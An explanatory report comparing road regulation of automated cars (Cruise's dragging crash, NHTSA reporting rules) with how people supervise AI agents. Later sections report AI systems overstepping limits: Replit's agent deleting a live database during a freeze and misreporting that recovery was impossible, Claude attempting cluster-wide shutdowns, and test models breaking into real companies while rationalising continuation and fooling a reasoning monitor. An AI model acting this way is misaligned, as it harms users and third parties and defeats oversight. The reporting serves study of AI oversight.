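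Drivers may adapt to a stricter camera just as they adapted to the torque sensor. Pnina Gershon, who worked on both of the month-long studies, calls a brief glance or touch that satisfies the monitor a "check behavior", according to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026). Requiring a two-second look makes this harder but still possible.

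Another approach is to give the driver more to do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a study comparing people used to systems that let them steer alongside the automation with people used to systems that switch off when they steer. The first group was more willing to put their hands on the wheel or steer in difficult situations. Autopilot switched off when the driver steered, which NHTSA had criticised that April. Experiments have also found that periodically returning control to the operator prevents complacency, and *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces this effect in a computer simulation of human attention. Bainbridge had suggested a short period of hands-on control in each factory shift, but advised against making the machine fail more often to keep people alert,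 since they would then stop trusting it.

Nearly all this evidence concerns drivers' behaviour rather than crashes. IIHS says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, and nobody has yet shown how many crashes a strict monitor prevents. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, whether the driver is steering by hand or using partial automation. The United States has no such requirement, so comparing crash records from the two may eventually give a better answer.

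## Permits, recalls, crash reports and the Cruise suspension

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the European Union until a national authority has approved it, so the EU could make distraction warnings a condition of sale. No American authority approves cars in advance. Federal regulators have to find problems afterwards, then persuade or order the manufacturer to fix them. California, however, requires driverless taxis to have permits from two state agencies before they can carry the public. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The state suspended the company's permits 22 days later.

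### Who has to show what

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA writes minimum safety standards for equipment such as brake hoses, mirrors and airbags, and manufacturers are responsible for meeting them. None of these standards tests whether software can drive, so a Level 2 system that runs red lights does not violate any federal standard. NHTSA can order a recall only after finding a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Its investigations usually last 4 to 18 months, during which customers normally keep using the system.

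In California, a company must get state approval before it operates self-driving cars on public roads. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

California's permit rules do not cover Level 2 systems, because a human is still driving. Tesla therefore needed no permit to put Full Self-Driving (FSD) in customers' cars, while Waymo and Cruise needed several to run much smaller fleets. This exemption makes sense if the human reliably corrects the software's mistakes, but research on drivers' attention gives little reason to expect that. The exemption also lets a company avoid the permit process by keeping the customer legally responsible for the driving.

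### The crash of October 2, 2023

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city had asked the commission to make the companies meet safety requirements before expanding, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). About a week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

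At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over, as it would after an ordinary collision, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

A human driver was at fault for the first impact, and Cruise's car may have had no chance of avoiding the second, but a software error caused the dragging. Neither California agency's approval had prevented it, and a permit review probably would not have, unless someone had thought to test what the car did with a person beneath it.

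### What Cruise left out

Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that Cruise showed the two agencies a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and asked for the rest of the footage.

Cruise gave federal officials more information, but not in its written report. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a 2024 statement by the US Attorney's Office for Northern California, describes a video call with NHTSA on the morning of October 3. Cruise's staff left the dragging out of their spoken summary. They tried to play a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video later that day.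 Its written report still omitted the dragging, although NHTSA had asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form.

| Date | Days after the crash | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 2023 | 1 | Cruise briefs state and federal officials and files its first report to NHTSA, without the dragging |
| October 11 | 9 | Cruise files a second report, also without it |
| October 13 | 11 | The DMV receives the full video |
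| October 24 | 22 | The DMV suspends the permits |
| November 3 | 32 | Cruise describes the dragging in a report to NHTSA for the first time |
| September 26, 2024 | 360 | NHTSA and Cruise sign a consent order with a $1.5 million penalty |
| November 2024 | About 410 | Cruise admits submitting a false report and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 10, 2024 | 435 | General Motors says it will stop funding the robotaxi business |

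Cruise had given NHTSA the complete video, so this was not a simple attempt to hide the evidence. Perhaps some of its staff thought the video made a written account unnecessary. But a regulator overseeing dozens of companies relies on their written reports to decide which videos to watch. The DMV might have taken longer to find out if the two agencies had not shared information.

### The suspension and the penalties

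The DMV gave two reasons for the suspension. The car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was hurt, and the omission had made it harder for the department to judge whether they were safe. Both were grounds for suspension under state rules. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not lift the suspension. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date, and Cruise had to stop operating its driverless cars until it showed that it had corrected the problems. CBS News reported that Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

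Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and, about a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Newsday. It replaced its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle allegations of a cover-up that could have cost it $1.5 million.

The federal penalties came to $2 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors. They came with conditions that were probably more demanding than the money. The agreement with prosecutors put the criminal charge on hold for three years while Cruise ran a safety compliance programme. NHTSA's *Consent Order* required regular reports for two years, covering:

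- the number of cars and miles driven in each postal area
- every software update expected to affect the driving
- known traffic violations, including those for which no police officer had issued a ticket
- the measures Cruise used to judge safety, with the results that would lead it to expand or cut back

Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA in 2026 to collect mileage and traffic violations from every company. NHTSA had obtained both from Cruise in 2024, but only as part of a settlement. General Motors gave up the Cruise business 75 days after the settlement was signed, soon after the first operating report was due, so the agency had little time to learn from the reporting.

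General Motors cited the cost of building up a robotaxi business and growing competition when it moved Cruise's work into driver assistance for its own cars. The suspension was therefore not the only cause, and the DMV had left Cruise a way to regain its permits. But in the year after the suspension, Cruise carried no passengers in driverless cars in its main city, while Waymo kept carrying them there.

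### Weeks against years

| Case | Starting point | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, driverless permits | Crash, October 2023 | California suspends the permits | 22 days |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones | Cars enter closed lanes, May 2026 | California bars the cars from freeways | About 6 months |
| Tesla Autopilot | NHTSA opens an investigation, August 2021 | Tesla files a recall | 28 months |
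| Tesla FSD in poor visibility | NHTSA opens an investigation, October 2024 | NHTSA moves to an engineering analysis | 17 months |
| Tesla's marketing | California DMV accuses Tesla, 2022 | DMV adopts a finding that Tesla broke the law | More than 3 years |

The table understates how long NHTSA took to act in the Tesla cases because it counts from the day an investigation opened. The Autopilot recall came more than seven and a half years after Joshua Brown's death in May 2016.

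The California DMV was both the fastest and the slowest of these regulators. It could act against Cruise before holding a hearing, but to act against Tesla's advertising it had to prove an accusation before a judge, and even then it gave the company time to change its wording. The difference in speed therefore had more to do with the agency's legal powers than with the competence of its staff.

Some of the gap also comes from differences between the cases. Video showed Cruise's car doing something plainly dangerous, and there was no driver to share the blame. NHTSA had to examine hundreds of Autopilot crashes and work out how much the driver, the car and the road had each contributed. Suspending Cruise's cars also inconvenienced only one company and its passengers, whereas switching off Autopilot would have taken a feature away from two million owners who had paid for it. Stopping a system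 sold without prior approval upsets more people the longer it has been on sale.

Permits do not guarantee speed either, as the six months that California took over Waymo's freeway driving show.

### The crash reports

Before 2021, NHTSA learned of many automated-vehicle crashes from news reports and complaints. The Standing General Order of June 29, 2021 requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads in which a Level 2 or more advanced system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company must report a crash once it hears of it from any source, including a customer's claim or a newspaper, even if it has not verified the account.

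The order defines a crash broadly enough to include a collision between two other vehicles if someone alleges that the automated car contributed to it, for example by braking suddenly. Waymo's published safety comparison excludes such crashes, so the federal reports can include harm that its headline figures omit. But the order does not require a company to search for crashes it has not heard about, which is a weakness when a damaged car sends no data.

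In April 2025 NHTSA rewrote the order, effective June 16. Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said manufacturers would be able to "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025).

| | From 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious crash | Within one day, with an update on the tenth | Within five days |
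| Level 2 crash whose only trigger is that a vehicle needed towing | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Minor crash of a Level 3 to 5 vehicle | Monthly report for any property damage | Monthly report if damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone |

A crash counts as serious if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For Level 3 to 5 vehicles, a crash in which a vehicle is towed also counts.

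Four extra days to report a crash probably matter little, since Cruise met the one-day deadline and still left out the most important fact. No longer requiring reports of some very minor bumps also seems reasonable. The change for Level 2 systems is harder to defend. Most police-reported crashes do not set off an airbag, so many crashes that leave a car too damaged to drive will now fall outside the order unless someone goes to hospital or the crash involves a person outside a car. Level 2 systems have the most users and need no prior approval, so crash reports are more important for them than for robotaxis.

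Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company may ask the agency to keep three parts of a report from the public:

- the version of the automation
- whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain
- the written account of what happened

NHTSA still sees all three, and a company has to justify each request to withhold them. But outsiders may learn that a person died and not which software was driving, whether it was meant to work there, or what it did. Cruise's omission was in the written account, so under these rules the public might never have been able to spot it.

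A late or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day. At that rate, the maximum penalty for a single misleading report left uncorrected for 31 days, as Cruise's first one was, would be about $864,000. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million, which a company could reach only through many such reports.

The 2025 version of the order expires after three years, in April 2028. Before that rewrite, NHTSA had said it would propose making the reporting requirements permanent, according to Mondaq. The main federal source of information about these systems still depends on an order that the agency can rewrite or let lapse.

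### Federal plans in late 2026

Federal law requires carmakers to get permission before building a car that breaks a safety standard, such as one without pedals or mirrors. They can apply to sell up to 2,500 such vehicles a year. On July 30, 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, received an exemption for its vehicles, which look nothing like ordinary cars. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that the exemption lasts two years and comes with closer oversight. American regulators do not review a car's driving software before it reaches the public.

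In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no human will ever drive, which would help Tesla's Cybercab. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, also plans standards for how driverless cars behave, with tests of their performance, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

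The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* repeated the promise of a first competency standard in September. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the strategy creates no binding obligations. NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE to develop performance standards. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that this work should not replace binding federal rules.

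In the meantime, NHTSA relies on persuasion for problems that no standard covers. Morrison told companies in July to keep their cars out of the way of emergency workers, and a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for this. Safety self-assessments are still voluntary, more than six years after the NTSB asked NHTSA to require them. By March 2026, 33 companies had submitted one, and 24 of these were public.

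Congress has not passed a general law on automated cars either. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require each manufacturer to write a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Waymo uses. States could no longer ban the sale of a system that has one, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the bill advanced in the House in February by 12 votes to 11, with Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored it, voting against it.

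A House committee left the bill out of the highway funding package it passed in the spring, but the package includes a similar system for driverless lorries that would let a federal agency override stricter state laws. Congress had until September 30 to renew highway funding (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). In mid-November campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the package (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

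If the SELF DRIVE Act passed in this form, a state could lose some of the power that California used against Cruise. The extent of the loss would depend on whether a court treated suspending a permit as a partial ban on selling the system. A manufacturer's own safety case would be a weak substitute for that power, because it covers only the risks the company has thought of, and Cruise had not allowed for a person under the car.

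### Approval abroad

European countries approve driver assistance before sale, under detailed technical rules that FSD did not fit. Tesla therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers new technology that existing rules do not allow for. One country's authority may approve such a system provisionally for its own roads if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as the rules require. Other countries may accept that decision or wait for one covering the whole EU. Tesla applied in the Netherlands, and the Dutch regulator approved FSD.

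FSD reached European customers more than five years after it reached American ones. Europeans missed years of whatever benefit it brought, but they avoided the early versions, including the one that rolled through stop signs.

Britain's **Automated Vehicles Act 2024** sets up a scheme to authorise self-driving cars. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher bar than the average motorist. The company behind an authorised car is answerable for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for it while the system is on. The Act also lets ministers reserve marketing terms for authorised vehicles, so a company could commit an offence by advertising a supervised system as self-driving. The government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless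 taxis before then.

China restricted public betas after a crash in March 2025, when a Xiaomi car hit a barrier on a motorway in Anhui province seconds after its driver had taken over from the driver-assistance system. Three people died. The following month the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in carmakers and told them not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, not to test unfinished features on customers, and not to send out certain software updates without approval. Tesla's programme in the United States relied on all three practices.

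| Place | Supervised systems (Level 2) | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No approval; recall after a defect | No approval, unless the car breaks a design standard |
| California | No permit | Permits from two agencies |
| European Union | Approval before sale | Approval before use, under EU and national rules |
| Britain | Approval before sale | Authorisation under the 2024 Act, once in force |
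| China | Approval of models and some updates; no public beta | Government permits, mostly for set areas |

### The cost of waiting

An estimated 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, and the industry argues that each year of delay in adopting safer cars adds to the total. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames the delay on people who profit from crashes. The number of added deaths depends on how many miles the new cars would replace. If driverless cars did 1% of American driving and had 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers over the same miles, a year's delay in reaching that share would mean about 315 more deaths.

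The 80% figure is an assumption, because even Waymo has driven too few miles to measure its death rate. It is roughly the reduction Waymo reports in crashes with injuries, so it is a reasonable guess for Waymo but not for a company with a worse record or none. If the cars were 20% more dangerous than human drivers, the same 1% would cause about 79 extra deaths a year. The argument is weaker still for supervised systems, because the IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

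California issues permits in stages instead of requiring proof of safety in advance. A company can collect the evidence as it tests, and the state keeps the power to stop it. This answers a stronger version of the industry's case, that proving a car safe takes so many miles that no company could do it in advance. If regulators required such proof, safer cars would never arrive.

Permit requirements have probably caused some delay, including part of the two years between Waymo's first driverless cars in San Francisco and its opening to everyone there. The delay is clearer in Washington, D.C., which still does not allow cars without a driver. Charles Allen, a council member, has proposed a bill that would create a permit system and cap the number of vehicles, and he sees an advantage in learning from the cities that went first. At a hearing in July, some disabled residents supported the bill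 because ride-hailing drivers refuse passengers with guide dogs. These residents must wait while the city learns what it can from San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin.

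## How people supervise publicly released AI agents

California requires no permit for a car whose driver is supposed to correct the car's mistakes. Developers released most AI agents on similar terms, with the customer supervising. The customer's main tool is the approval prompt, in which the agent asks permission before it acts. From October 2024, developers released computer-use and browser agents as previews with such prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked by default before running any command or changing any file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

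By late 2026 ordinary subscribers had agents too. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in about six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). In December OpenAI opened Dots, its personal agents, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any account the user connects.

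The most detailed measurements of how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, so they describe programmers, who can usually read the commands they approve. People who use a personal agent may know less about what it is doing, though a request to spend $40 is easier to understand than a line of code.

### What users do with approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

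A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, because most of a coding agent's requests are harmless and someone who read every prompt carefully might still accept 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work, so they were quite willing to say no when the question seemed worth their time.

Many users also reduced how often they were asked for approval. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Tesla drivers had to fool a sensor to silence the reminders, whereas Claude Code had a setting that turned off its prompts, although Anthropic put the word "dangerously" in the setting's name.

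Anthropic measured how often supervisors miss a dangerous mistake, which the road studies had not done. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was looking for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which software, rather than the user, decides whether to approve a command.

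| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Claude Code can show a developer dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day, so many real users would see more than 50.

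Real users may do better than the testers, who were working on someone else's project and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify showing fewer prompts, which lets Claude work for longer without stopping. Even so, these doubts can't explain all of the gap between 14% and 89%. A tester who checked only the commands that auto mode had let through would have caught six of the 116.

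### Giving the approvals to software

Anthropic concluded that users should make fewer of these decisions. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate AI model) checks actions that could do harm and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the work. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on August 14. In October it said it would do the same in most of its Claude apps.

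The classifier makes mistakes too. In the March tests it allowed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted while working for Anthropic's staff. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with invented cases. Anthropic used the results to improve it, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

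In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approved every action carefully. The August experiment suggests that few people are that careful. Anthropic still advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. This comparison has the same weakness as Tesla's comparison of FSD with manual driving, because users choose the mode. A careful developer may keep approving actions by hand when the work is risky.

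With auto mode on, the user decides only the cases that the classifier cannot settle, much as the operators Bainbridge described in automated plants were left with the tasks that could not be automated. People may read a rare prompt more carefully than the fiftieth in a row, but they will know less about what the agent has been doing. Anthropic's experiment did not test how well people handle these rarer prompts.

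### Whether experienced users supervise worse

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code before auto mode existed. The Decoder reported that new users let Claude do everything without approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

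The first pair of figures resembles the change in drivers who relaxed over a month with Pilot Assist, but Anthropic interprets the two pairs together as a change of strategy. In its view, new users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Claude Code asked about every action by default, so some of the change may only be people adjusting the product to their preferences.

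Experienced users may be supervising agents differently but no worse. If people catch only about one dangerous command in seven at a prompt, they lose little by giving up prompts, and they could use the attention they save to watch the work as a whole.

The interruption figures cannot settle how well experienced users supervise the agent. New users can refuse an action at the prompt, which does not count as an interruption, so the rise from 5% to 9% does not mean that experienced users correct the agent more often. Like a driver taking over, an interruption shows that the person noticed something, but not how much they missed. Watching also works only if harm develops slowly enough to stop, and a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can react. People who distrust the agent probably give up on it long before their 750th session, so part of the difference between new and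 experienced users may come from who keeps using it.

Experienced developers also rely on shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use software agents, documents their rules of thumb for coping with the difficulty of reviewing an agent's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and will usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

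### The argument that agents wear out their supervisors

Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at Data & Society, a research institute. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the way developers build agents makes this worse. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. A person supervising an agent has to follow its reasoning, plans, tools and results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them, while also trying to get their own work done.
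2. Developers design agents to display what the agent produces and give little thought to what the supervisor needs to know. Faced with this, people fall back on quick judgements and approve by habit.
3. The person does less of the underlying work, so they gradually lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. Beginners may never acquire them.
4. Developers treat users' approval as a sign of success when they evaluate and train agents. A tired supervisor approves whatever is confident and easy to skim, so training could produce more output of that kind, which makes the next supervisor less critical.

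The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the second, since its testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. The third rests partly on developers' own accounts and on other kinds of work, including early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop in the fourth step as potential. It could plausibly begin if users approve 97% of actions, because their approval is then a very weak signal of which actions were right.

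They propose six kinds of remedy, some for developers and some for the organisations that use agents.

| Kind of remedy | Example | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Users record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation | Developer |
| Better-designed decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and the user reviews all of it together | Mainly the developer |
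| Monitoring the supervisor | The system plants a known error to see whether the user catches it | Developer or employer |
| Training | Users regularly do the underlying task without AI | Employer |
| Scheduling | Enforced breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | Employer |
| Roles | The person who approves the work does not benefit from approving it | Employer |

Uber adopted similar measures for its operators after the Tempe crash, which it could do as their employer. Someone who pays $20 a month for a personal agent has no employer to schedule breaks or check how they review its work, so only the developer's remedies would apply to them. Mitchell and colleagues also concede that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could use for other purposes, and that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

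One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Experience with cars supports their argument, since Tesla drivers learned how long they could ignore Autopilot's reminders. Another objection is that better explanations from agents would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that explanations help only in part, because an explanation can be wrong and can lead people to trust an agent too much.

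Anthropic agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that people approve too readily, but it responded by having software make the decision, while they want developers to help people decide well. For routine commands, the evidence so far favours Anthropic, because a redesigned prompt would have to make people about six times better at catching danger to match the classifier. Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger case on larger decisions, because users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they can still exercise judgement when a developer asks them about more than a single command.

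### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from customers' descriptions. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

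The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, but he restored it himself. He told Fortune (2025) that he would no longer accept such a claim from the agent without challenging it.

Lemkin's freeze, like the list of suitable roads in Tesla's manual, was only advice, however many times he repeated it. The agent also had direct access to the live app's data, because Replit used one database for both the development and live versions. Lemkin had not realised this, so he could not have known how much damage a wrong command might do.

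Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate the two databases automatically, make it easier to restore earlier versions, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. According to Replit's 2026 documentation, the agent works on a development database, and the published app uses a different one. This separation resembles a geofence, because the limit no longer depends on the agent following an instruction. SaaStr noted that users still could not enforce a complete freeze on changes to the code.

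The incident supports the argument for releasing agents while they are still weak better than most incidents do. The harm was reversible, the customer became more sceptical, and the developer changed its design within days. However, SaaStr pointed out that sharing one database had never been safe enough for a serious commercial app, so Replit should not have needed a customer's loss to learn this.

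Coding agents still attempt destructive actions, and they can now do more damage. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude, during a long session for Anthropic staff, tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode's classifier stopped Claude before the commands ran.

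### Tests that reached real companies

The closest match to Uber's test car is a model that comes into contact with outsiders while a company is testing it. AI developers test how well their models can hack to decide what safeguards to add. In one common exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. In 2026, Claude models doing these exercises gained access to the systems of real organisations in four incidents, which Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

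Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models, had built all of the exercises. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open without either company knowing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traced the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look, and one fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of its live data, which Anthropic judged the most serious impact. Anthropic was most concerned by the behaviour of another model, Claude Mythos 5, which released harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers and then got into a security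 company's database.

Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it builds into its released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Uber had likewise switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Anthropic later checked whether the safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. The hacking safeguards on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two.

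Like Uber's managers, Anthropic had a recording of the problem and had not looked at it. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the company generally reviewed only a sample of the records. It started searching 141,006 runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and found three incidents by the next day. The search missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found in August. At first Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed anything.

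OpenAI's case was different because its models were in a sealed test environment. They used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out, then broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incident to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's case. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

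Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, during another test that Irregular ran. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional company in the test had the same name as a real one and that internet access was open by mistake. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, and so had different expectations of how the tests would run.

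| Incidents | When they happened | When the company knew | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | April 2026 at the earliest | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | August | September |
| Google, three companies | May 2026 | July | September 18 |

### Whether the models were also at fault

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly operational failures. The models had acted on a false statement about their surroundings, and in their written reasoning they described the real systems as part of the simulation. By September the company had changed its mind and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said.

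Anthropic reached the new view partly by editing the evidence the models saw and re-running them from particular points in the records. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the re-runs, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

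Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to two faults. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before, but its testing before release had not shown that they were this serious. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models always correctly stated first that the environment was a simulation, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

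Google said its incidents caused no damage and that it did not regard them as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, stopping each time it determined that it had entered a real company's systems. But Anthropic also attributed its own incidents mainly to operational failure until it looked more closely, and Anthropic's research model had stopped too.

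### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now runs a classifier that watches tests as they happen, blocks attempts to break out, ends the run and alerts a person. It moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to certain practices:

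- keep tests off the internet by default, and check this before each evaluation
- state which systems the model may touch, and tell it not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none
- confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look elsewhere
- monitor every run while it is happening

Irregular said it had fixed the known problems and added safeguards. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not already been monitoring such tests in real time.

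Monitoring software can also be misled. Anthropic found that a new kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing was real. To guard against this risk, Anthropic had designed auto mode's classifier to read the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations.

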